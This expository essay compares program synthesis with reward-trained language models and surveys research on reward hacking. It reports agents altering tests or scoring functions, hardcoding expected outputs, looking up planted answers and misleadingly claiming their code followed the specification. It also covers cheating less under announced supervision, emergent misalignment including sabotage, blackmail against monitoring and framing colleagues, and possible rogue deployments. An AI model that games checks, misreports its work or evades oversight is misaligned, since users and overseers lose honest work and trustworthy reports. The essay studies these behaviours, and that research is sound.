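In a real network, many layers of weights interact, so it is much harder to work out which functions training tends to produce. Training usually starts from random weights and uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random batch of examples. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce different functions.

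### A network that memorized before it computed

Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, argues that training a neural network and searching through programs may still arrive at similar results. The hypothesis is that deep learning works because it finds simple programs that explain the data. Furman uses "program" to mean a computation built from small steps that each use only a few inputs, which excludes one big table of answers.

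In the main example, reported in 2022, Power and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. Numbers wrap round to 0 after 112, much as hours do on a clock. The network trains on perhaps 30 percent of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gets all the training pairs right but does no better than chance on the others, as a lookup table would.

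If training continues, accuracy on the other pairs eventually jumps from chance to nearly perfect within a few thousand steps. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking."

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the network adds after the jump. It places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. On an ordinary clock, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Together they make 450 degrees, which is the same position as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock, and 7 + 8 is indeed 3 modulo 12. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them with identities such as

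cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, the maximum. On the clock, the next number scores cos 30° ≈ 0.87, which is close to the right answer's score, so the network uses several circles with different spacing. On a second circle, where each number is 150 degrees from the last, the same wrong answer scores −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbour.

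The table and the trigonometry fit the training pairs equally well, so the fit cannot explain why the network changed from one to the other. In this case, it changed because of weight decay, a penalty that constantly pulls the weights towards zero and is smaller for the trigonometric solution than for the table. This has the same form as the earlier comparison between a rule of K bits and a table of m·b bits, but weight decay measures the size of the weights, not the length of a program, and somebody explicitly wrote this preference into the training procedure.

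A synthesizer that stops at the first program that fits the examples would have returned the table. The network eventually learned to add, but a user who judged it by its training pairs would have seen perfect results long before then.

Furman also discusses a 2017 experiment with an image classifier. The classifier generalized well when researchers trained it on real labels. When they trained a network with the same design on random labels, it memorized them almost perfectly. Networks can therefore store answers as a lookup table does, and designers cannot remove this ability as they might remove a building block from a synthesizer's language. Whether a network memorizes answers this way depends on the data and the training.

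These cases show that gradient descent can find a program-like solution, but not that it usually does. Furman acknowledges that such clear results are rare. Researchers also haven't agreed on what counts as a program inside a network. We can gradually change one set of weights into another that computes by a different method, with no definite point where one program becomes the other.

### Replies to Furman

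In the comments on the post, a researcher with a doctorate from a program synthesis lab objected to the comparison. Trying programs one by one is a standard synthesis technique, and practical synthesizers use languages tailored to a type of task. Furman's ideal learner is closer to Solomonoff's, which considers every program and gives shorter ones more weight. So even if Furman is right, results that depend on the small language of a tool like FlashFill may not apply to neural networks.

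Another commenter pointed out that all networks with the same design have the same number of weights, so none is a shorter program than another. On this view, the claim should be that training finds simple functions. A complete table of sums modulo 113 computes the same function as the trigonometric method, so it gives equally good answers.

Furman replied that many weights can be redundant, so the computation inside a large network can be small. Two networks that compute the same function can also change in different ways when training continues, so two models that behave identically today could learn different things from the next round of rewards. This doesn't happen with a synthesizer that restarts its search after each new example.

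Gradient descent can also miss a short program. Suppose each input has 100 bits, and the output is 1 if an odd number of ten particular bits are 1s, and 0 otherwise. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten bits. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so 50 examples would usually leave only the right one. But a guess based on nine of the ten bits would still be no better than chance, so training gives very little indication that the network is getting closer. A commenter noted that training time grows roughly as nᵏ, where n is the number of bits and k is the number that matter, which here gives 100¹⁰.

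Enumeration wouldn't help much here either, since it might have to try trillions of choices. The commenter also recalled a study with a bigger contrast, in which a network had to classify several simple images and report whether an odd number of them belonged to one class. Training failed beyond about four images. When the network also received the right answer for each image during training, it could handle up to 20. A compact solution existed in both cases, but gradient descent found it only when the network could learn the parts separately.

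Furman accepted these limits and added another. Some short programs produce outputs that look random to any efficient test, so a training method that could learn them quickly would break modern cryptography.

An enumerator that searches by size reaches the simplest program that fits before any other that fits. Gradient descent changes a network step by step, so it may easily approach a complicated function but be unable to reach a simpler one. A network could therefore learn a spurious rule even when the intended rule is shorter and fits every example.

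### Do networks favour simple functions?

Several experiments have tested this on functions with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018) gave untrained networks random weights and recorded which functions they computed. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones. A function's probability was also related to the size of the smallest logical formula that expresses it, which is close to what a synthesizer measures when it searches by size.

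A bias in random networks matters only if training preserves it. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) states the necessary assumption that training picks among the functions that fit the training data roughly in proportion to how often random weights would produce them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues write in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023) that earlier comparisons on many datasets and network designs support this as a first approximation.

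Mingard and colleagues then varied the strength of the bias to test whether it was responsible for good generalization. With one type of artificial neuron, networks that start with larger random weights have a weaker preference for simple functions. The researchers trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks got all 64 right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training data, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance, as expected from the earlier counting argument. The strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

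The preference has to be very strong to have this effect, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. There are about a thousand times as many functions of 20 bits as of 10. In the strongly biased network, each 20-bit function was also about a thousand times less likely than each 10-bit function, so the two differences cancelled. In the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but there were so many more complex functions that the network overfitted.

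The function that the strongly biased network learned most often was simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network usually learned one that was more complex. A synthesizer that returns "fourth element" when the user meant "last element" also chooses a function that is too simple. A preference for simplicity makes networks much better than chance, but it can lead them to learn a spurious function instead of the intended one.

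In another test, the researchers limited how complex a learned function could be. As they raised the limit beyond the complexity of the target, the random learner's errors increased steadily, while the strongly biased network's hardly changed. Padhi and colleagues found that synthesizers, by contrast, failed on more of the problems they had previously solved as their languages grew. Part of the reason for this difference is that a larger language slows a synthesizer's search, but a strong enough bias also seems to make the extra functions fairly harmless.

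Furman liked the ideas in this work and found the evidence adequate, but had doubts about how the researchers interpreted the theory. The experiments measured the complexity of a function's outputs, so they support the claim about simple functions better than the claim about simple programs. They also used tiny tasks with a correct label for every training input. A commenter on Furman's post noted that in practice, network design and how researchers prepare the data also affect generalization, so real networks must have biases besides simplicity.

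### What reinforcement adds

In those experiments, the learner received the right output for each training input. In RLVR, the model must write an answer before the verifier can score it. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to the same task. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every answer gets the same score, the group provides no training signal.

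An answer can therefore earn a reward only if the model sometimes writes it. If the model writes a particular spurious answer 1 percent of the time, that answer will appear in about 8 percent of groups of eight answers. If the model writes it once in a million attempts, it will appear in about one group in 125,000, and training may never reward it. An enumerator would eventually reach the equivalent program, however strange, if its language contained that program and no earlier program fit the examples.

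Thus, the text a model learned from before RLVR largely determines which spurious answers it can find. Pretraining plays the role of both the program language and the ranking. But these limits can change, because different answers depend on the same weights. Rewarding one answer can make a related one more likely, even one the model almost never wrote before. Later training can also introduce new spurious answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* cites work by Khalifa and colleagues in which reinforcement learning amplified exploits that models had picked up during earlier fine-tuning.

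### When reward rises and correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* also analyses what happens when a verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which it calls hacks. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer. This is also the average reward. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The probability of a correct answer is then

p(1 − q)

Suppose training raises p from 0.5 to 0.6 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The reward has gone up, but the probability of a correct answer has fallen from 0.40 to 0.36. At any moment, correctness falls if

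p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost because more of the accepted answers are hacks. The right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers.

Whether q rises depends on how the network's weights connect the different kinds of answer. For each kind, let s be the average direction in which the weights would have to move to make such answers more likely. Writing C for correct answers, H for hacks and R for rejected answers, q rises exactly when

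(s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q · |s_H − s_C|² > 0

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and if the directions stay the same, it grows with q, because hacks account for more of the reward when they are more common.

Suppose a very small model can give only one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, and has a separate weight for each, with each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its weight. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the hacked share rises only if q is above one half. The verifier rewards both accepted answers equally, but whichever is more common at the start gains on the other. A synthesizer's ranking does not normally change in this way during its search. In a real network the answers share weights, so the threshold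 could be higher or lower than one half.

The results of the paper's simulations also depended heavily on the share of accepted answers that were hacks at the start. When that share was 10 percent, reward and correctness both rose. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell. At 50 percent, it fell throughout.

The training record does not show which of these is happening. It contains the tasks, the model's answers and the verifier's scores, which would be the same whether the accepted answers were all correct or partly wrong. The paper proves that no monitor can distinguish the two situations from the record alone, and that no adjustment to training based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. A synthesizer has the same limitation. But a person who understands the task has information that the proof assumes the monitor lacks, and could spot a list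 of trains by reading it.

The paper proposes getting this extra information from audits that check whether some of the accepted answers are really correct. At each step, its method changes the weights to make the audited hacks less likely. That change alone could also make correct answers less likely, and in one simulation it did at first. The method therefore removes the part of the change that would affect how quickly overall acceptance grows. Since the verifier accepts all correct answers, any probability that the remaining change takes from hacks goes to correct answers.

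In a test of this, a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying the hint earned the reward.

| Training | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 2.2% |
| Verifier, with audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% |
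| Verifier, with audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |

With the verifier alone, the model ended up passing the check 99.4 percent of the time. The audits worked even when they covered only a quarter of the accepted answers. But this setup favoured hacking, because the researchers first trained the model on as many hacks as correct answers and then put a hack in every prompt. The experiment shows that training with a faulty check can replace correct answers with hacks, but not how often this happens with real tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but some of the software tests discussed earlier do.

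### An experiment with naturally weak tests

Zhang's experiment gives some evidence about ordinary flaws in tests. It compared small code models trained with about three tests per task to models trained with about 105. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before seeing the results. The weaker tests would count as acceptable if they lowered performance on new tasks by less than 1.5 percentage points. They met this criterion, since the difference was 0.2 points, with an upper limit of 0.75. This null result rules out a large effect at this scale, but not a small one. When training continued to 800 steps, Zhang found no growth in the share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests.

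The main model produced 2,821 programs that were rewarded but failed the stronger tests. Zhang examined them all and judged 48 percent to be genuinely wrong, while the others failed for reasons such as faulty tests or time limits. For two other models, the shares judged wrong were 45 and 63 percent. Training with the weaker tests raised the main model's training reward by about 8 points but did not measurably change its performance on new tasks.

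Zhang could largely predict which tasks would produce wrong rewards. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. On tasks with at least one such program, 46 percent of the programs rewarded during training failed the stronger tests, compared with 2 percent on the other tasks.

Zhang also looked at 11 cases where a particular wrong output kept earning rewards. In nine of them, the original models' programs that passed the weak tests gave this output at least as often as the trained models' programs did. Zhang concludes that the tests selected errors the models already made rather than introducing new ones. This supports the view that pretraining determines which spurious answers a model can reach, at least for models of this size.

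In about 12 percent of the main model's groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the stronger tests. In those groups, training encouraged only these programs, so it is surprising that they did not become more common.

The condition for q suggests a possible explanation, though neither study tested it. On the task with the most persistent errors, the 55 wrong programs that Zhang confirmed were all different, so the rewards may have moved the weights in different directions. In the digit task, by contrast, copying the hint worked every time.

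After training with the weaker tests, the main model did 1.6 points worse on new tasks whose original tests were weak. This exploratory result was less reassuring, but a few tasks accounted for most of the difference, and it did not clearly appear in the other two models.

### Can anyone read what the network learned?

A user who receives the program first(x) can see that it doesn't find the largest number. Language models can also write answers that people can read, such as a Python function or a rule about trains. But the model produces these answers using a procedure in its weights, and we would have to understand that procedure to predict what the model will write next time.

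Nanda and colleagues managed this for the network that adds modulo 113, which is small and has a single task. This is much harder to do for language models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported in 2025 that it took people a few hours to understand the computations its tools revealed, even for prompts of only tens of words.

Researchers can sometimes read individual parts of a larger network. Furman describes a 2020 study in which Olah and colleagues traced the connections inside InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One neuron that responds to cars receives input from neurons that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies.

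Understanding a program requires knowing how its parts are combined as well as what each part does. Every building block in the small list language is easy to understand, but you have to look at how they are combined to see that last(sort(x)) returns the largest number and first(sort(x)) returns the smallest. In a language model, many neurons contribute to each answer, and their connections matter as much as what each neuron does. Furman makes a similar point with a microprocessor running Atari games. Researchers who disabled its transistors one at a time would learn little about the games, even though the chip is running a program.

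A model's written reasoning is another source of evidence about how it reached an answer, but reasoning that matches the answer may not describe how the model produced it, as with the rules that models stated for the grid puzzles. An enumerator, by contrast, can record every program it tried and why each one failed.

### Which conclusions carry over?

| Conclusion from program search | Does it hold for trained networks? |
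|---|---|
| A few examples leave many wrong solutions | Yes. The number of functions that fit does not depend on the learner. |
| Passing the check does not show that a solution is the intended one | Yes. The training record can be identical either way. |
| Simple solutions have an advantage | Partly. Small networks favour simple functions, but gradient descent can miss some short programs. |
| A correct new example eliminates the programs that fail it | Partly. It discourages wrong behaviour, but a network can fit its examples only approximately. |
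| A larger language increases overfitting | Not necessarily. A strong preference for simple functions can offset it. |
| Removing building blocks can prevent lookup answers | No. Ordinary networks can memorize even random labels. |
| The ranking stays the same during the search | No. Reinforcement can favour an answer because it is already common. |
| The same examples always lead a deterministic synthesizer to the same program | No. The result can vary with the starting weights and the answers the model happens to write. |
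| People can read the result | Only the written answers. Reading the procedure in the weights is still slow and incomplete. |

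## What can a reward-trained model do that a synthesized program cannot?

A FlashFill program turns one string into another. It may produce the wrong string, but it cannot change the examples its user supplied, and FlashFill writes a new program for each task. A language model working as a coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits code until it submits its work, so it may be able to alter the tests used to score it. It can often state what the user meant and still do something else. Because training changes the weights the model uses for every task, the model can also apply a trick it learned on one task to another.

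### Altering the tests or the scoring

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, interfered with its own scoring. METR, which evaluates AI models, had given o3 programming and AI research tasks. In one run, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that gave every answer full marks. In another, where the task was to write a fast program, o3 found the correct result that the scorer had already computed and returned it.

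METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a general set of tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and on one of those tasks it eventually occurred in every run. One possible reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. But METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder and that the software around the model differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

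METR had also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

To find these cases, METR had to pick out suspicious runs and read them. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided much of this work by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written task. If the task implies that f(2) is 4, for example, one version of the tests expects 5 instead, and another expects both 4 and 5. A program that does what the task says will fail, so a pass shows that the model departed from the task. They told the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

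On 349 tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the versions with one changed expectation and 54 percent of those with contradictory expectations. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent of the contradictory versions, and o3 passed 49 percent. Rates were much lower on 103 self-contained problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 percent of the versions with one changed expectation.

On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models mostly edited the test files. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, including code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected output. A synthesizer could not edit the tests, but if its language has conditions, it can return code that recognizes a test, which is a lookup answer.

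A year later, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested newer models on 20 small Python tasks of the same kind. Four of the five tests for each task agreed with the specification and one contradicted it. The instructions told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. A run counted as cheating if the model edited the test file or wrote a program that passed the contradictory test. Each model had 120 runs.

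| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs in which it edited the test file | Cheating runs in which it clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The models edited the test file in only 27 of the 467 cheating runs. In the other 440, they wrote a program that fit all five tests, which is what a synthesizer does with its examples. Unlike a synthesizer, these models also had a written specification, and they did not follow it.

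The results for the two Claude models do not mean that Anthropic has solved the problem. *Coding or Cheating?*, a November 2026 study of twenty coding tasks, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and concluded that early reports of reward hacking "have been resolved in recent Claude models". But *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that all nine agents it tested cheated, at overall rates from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7. Claude Fable 5.1's rate was 46 percent. Opus 5.5 cheated in 62 percent of its runs on mathematical research, where cheating meant opening a planted file that supposedly held someone else's proof.

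Most of the cheating that Phan and colleagues measured was looking up answers, not changing a check. A synthesizer can't look up answers either, because it has no source to consult.

### Access or the kind of learner?

This kind of interference doesn't require a language model. One of the evolved programs described earlier deleted the files used to score it. Zhong and colleagues mention a 1998 case in which an evolutionary algorithm for landing aircraft got a perfect score by exploiting an arithmetic error in the simulator.

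A synthesizer would do the same if its designer allowed it. If the six-block list language had a seventh block, "accept", that marked every example as passed, a search by size would return it for every task, because it is a program of size one and comes first alphabetically. No designer would include this block, because a synthesizer doesn't need it. But a coding agent often needs to read, run and edit tests, so denying it access to them is harder.

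The experiments confirm that restricting models' access reduces cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on the impossible tasks fell to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided this drop in performance and stopped models from changing the tests, but did not stop them from writing code that recognized particular tests. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites another benchmark in which securing the environment reduced exploits by 87.7 percent.

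Access cannot fully explain the cheating, though, because Ozer and Nti gave every model the same files and tools, and the rates still ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

Learners also arrive at exploits in different ways. In an evolutionary algorithm, an exploit survives because it has just earned a high score. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests. Its behaviour there is evidence of what it had learned in training.

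Agents can also investigate how a scorer works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. Many had tasks that a mistake had made impossible. They also tried to get round a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented. METR read raw reasoning from about 1,300 runs but, because of the volume, relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and these were often unreliable.

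A synthesizer has no theory of its scorer, right or wrong. It only finds out whether each candidate fits.

### Stating the intent and doing something else

A synthesizer that returns "fourth element" when the user meant "last element" has no better estimate of the user's intent to draw on. This is true even of the pragmatic synthesizers, which contain a small model of the user, because they return the program that this model rates as most likely.

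A language model can plan an exploit and still report, when asked, that the exploit is not what the user intended. After o3 had planned one of its exploits, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted. METR contrasts this with the CoastRunners boat, which had no general knowledge of racing and so could not have known that its behavior was unintended.

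The reasoning a model writes while it works is better evidence of what guided a run than an answer given afterwards, although it can also be incomplete. Ozer and Nti had two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, read the reasoning from the 467 cheating runs, and counted a judgement only when both agreed. The runs included GPT-5.6 Sol's own, but neither judge was told which model had produced the reasoning. In 97 percent of the runs, the model recognized in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification. In 34 percent, it called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 35 percent it considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice.

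Agents showed less explicit awareness in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. In 113 of the 681 runs with reward hacking, the agent questioned whether its method was valid. In another 291, it identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. Perhaps using a planted shortcut is easier to mistake for a legitimate method than passing a test that openly contradicts the instructions.

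*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that hacks are deliberate because models acknowledge the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and because a model that hacks once almost always does so again in the same run. Acknowledging the rules is good evidence of this, but the repetition is weaker evidence, since a model that had misunderstood a rule would probably also repeat its mistake.

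Phan and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After a checking tool had rejected seven of its designs, it found a file of designs by a colleague. According to its reasoning summary, it concluded that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at the file, but its next action was to read it.

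A model's statements about cheating in general are also a poor guide to whether it will cheat. Ozer and Nti presented seven models with workplace dilemmas that offered an honest option and a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the shortcut in none of its 200 dilemmas but cheated in 86 percent of its coding runs.

None of this requires a model to have intentions in the human sense. Ozer and Nti explicitly make no claim that the models feel stress or temptation. A model only has to be able to describe the user's intent correctly and act against it in the same run.

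### Is it a misunderstanding?

"Fourth element" is easy to call a misunderstanding, because one more example would have supplied the missing information. Some language model failures could also be misunderstandings. Ozer and Nti mentioned both the specification and the tests in their instructions but didn't say which had priority, so a model could reasonably have guessed that passing the tests mattered more. Kimi K3 usually fit the contradictory test openly, explaining the problem and asking for the test to be corrected.

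Phan and colleagues criticize impossible tasks because an agent might conclude that the assignment is broken and try to repair it. They designed their own tasks so that honest success seemed possible. They also found that small changes in wording affect cheating, which fell sharply when they changed a chess task to ask for a demonstration of chess ability instead of a win against the best chess algorithms.

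The best evidence for this view is how well a clear instruction can work. Ozer and Nti ran 280 more episodes with a short note added to the prompt that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable. No model cheated in any of them, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had cheated every time before. Zhong and colleagues similarly reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the self-contained problems with contradictory tests from 92 to 1 percent by changing the prompt.

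But besides clarifying the user's intent, the addition made it clear that the models could succeed without passing every test. The cheating may have stopped because the models now understood what the user wanted or because passing the contradictory test no longer seemed necessary, and the experiment can't show which.

Other results are harder to explain as misunderstandings. METR added instructions to a task on which o3 often cheated. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and most runs still included a plan to hack. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs, although METR thinks o3 could probably tell that the story was contrived.

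Some models also gave misleading reports. Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained the conflict to the user, and in 64 of its 120 reports it stated or implied that its code followed the specification. A model that had merely guessed wrong about priorities would have had no reason to mislead the user.

Some models also cheated less when they were told about supervision. In half of the original runs, Ozer and Nti included a note that a human auditor would review every file change. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the note and 26 of 60 with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 97 to 75 percent, while the rates of the other three models that cheated hardly changed. The note gave no new information about what the program should do, though it may have suggested that following the specification was important. These comparisons were exploratory.

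So more information about the task would not fix all of these failures. METR suggests that its evaluations are more like the tasks on which developers train models to get high scores than the situations in which they train models to follow instructions. If so, a model might describe the user's intent correctly because it was trained to follow instructions, but still pursue a high score because it was trained to do that on similar tasks.

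### Carrying a habit to other tasks

A synthesizer that returns "fourth element" starts the next task with the same language and usually the same ranking, so its mistake doesn't affect later tasks. Reinforcement learning, however, changes a model that people then use for many purposes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a shortcut that exploits one weakness can develop into a general strategy of pursuing whatever an evaluator rewards.

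In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) traced this process in small open models. The model must solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its answer and another containing the test, can change both, and is rewarded if the test passes. Because arithmetic is easy to check, the researchers could count how often a model passed without solving the puzzle.

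Only two of eight models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning was their only training on the task. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. The fine-tuned models still hardly ever cheated at first, but most learned to during the reinforcement learning that followed. Llama 3.1 8B never did, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating more than 96 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its cheating stayed near zero and it solved more puzzles than in any other condition.

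They also tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. The table shows how often another language model judged a solution that passed the visible tests to be cheating.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | Not given | 17% (3% after fine-tuning alone) |

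The models had mostly learned to disable the test in the puzzles, but on HumanEval they copied expected outputs into their code. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit rewards, not just one technique. These percentages count only programs that passed, so a drop in honest solutions could also have raised them. But penalizing cheating during reinforcement learning cut the figure for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 38 to 15 percent, so the cheating itself probably caused much of the increase.

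*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzles and added a reward for resembling human demonstrations. The model cheated very little, even though 10 percent of the demonstrations contained cheating, and it solved almost as many puzzles as a model rewarded only for real solutions. This suggests that a few demonstrations of cheating need not teach a model to cheat if something else in training discourages it.

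A model may also know how to exploit a check but not do so unprompted. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models that researchers fine-tuned on examples of exploits and then tested on 13 new types. Both found about 35 percent of the new exploits when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B exploited the tasks about 25 percent of the time, and Qwen 3 32B less than 5 percent.

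Synthesizers can carry errors from one task to another, but only in a limited way. If some of the programs that Singh and Gulwani labelled correct were spurious, their ranking would have learned to favour similar programs on later tasks. But a ranking can only reorder the programs in FlashFill's language. A bad ranking could make FlashFill choose the wrong programs for names and dates, but those programs would still only transform text.

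### From cheating to broader misalignment

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking could lead to much broader misbehaviour. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to hack Anthropic's coding environments went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in many unrelated situations.

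Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce the result at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They told the models about the available exploits, either in the prompt or by first training them on invented documents describing the exploits. Most of the models learned to hack, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. In the highest-scoring run that used only the documents, misaligned behaviour averaged 12.8 percent across six tests. Most of this came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague for wrongdoing and did so 65 percent of the time. The average for the other five was about 2 percent.

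Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about exploits. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. Their measures of misalignment included whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system.

The spread seems to depend partly on how the training presents the hacking. In *inoculation prompting*, researchers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable for the task. The model still learns to hack, but in Jose and Stastny's experiment it was afterwards about as well aligned as models that had never learned to hack. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found the method effective, but Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit.

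Jose and Stastny also tried to convey the same message earlier, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke more favourably of hacking, but when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than it did without the documents. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the ordinary hacking runs. What the model said about hacking therefore didn't predict how learning to hack would affect it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also raises the concern that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it.

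If the spread of misalignment depends on the model associating hacking with misconduct, rewarding spurious programs may be less dangerous than rewarding deliberate exploits. Zhang makes a similar point about the small code models trained with weak tests. The wrong programs that earned rewards looked like honest attempts and did not tamper with anything, so they lacked the association with misconduct that seems to drive emergent misalignment. Zhang's experiment did not test this explanation.

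These training experiments show what can happen when researchers make exploits easy to find, but not how often ordinary training has the same effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes a review of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and a motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating on their own without any person knowing.

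## Which remedies from program synthesis work for reward-trained models?

Synthesis researchers have several methods for finding out which of the many programs that fit the examples is the one the user meant. In most of them, researchers compare candidate programs and ask about the differences. Training normally produces a single network, so these methods work for reward-trained models only if developers can create alternative networks to compare with it. Stronger checks don't require alternatives, but their effect depends on whether developers train against them or keep them out of training.

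### Asking about the right input

A synthesizer without a complete specification can ask the user about a *distinguishing input*, on which two programs that fit the examples so far give different outputs. "Last element" and "fourth element" agree on every four-element list, but on [8,3,9,1,6] they return 6 and 1. Without such a question, the participant who taught "last element" would have had to think of a five-element list.

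With more candidates, some questions are better than others. After the single example [3,1,2] → 3, four of the earlier programs still fit:

| Question | First element | Length | Largest element | Larger of first and last | Programs left after the least helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5] | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| [1,5] | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| [2,7,4] | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

A tool called SampleSy picks the input whose least helpful answer still rules out the most programs, so it would ask about [2,7,4].

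SampleSy chooses its questions from a fixed set of inputs. Once the remaining programs agree on the whole set, it returns one of them, although they may differ on other inputs. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 95 tasks with tables or JSON, a format for nested data. SampleSy found the intended program in 77.5 percent of them, even though an oracle answered every question correctly. Most of the failures came from the fixed set of inputs.

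### Multiple-choice questions

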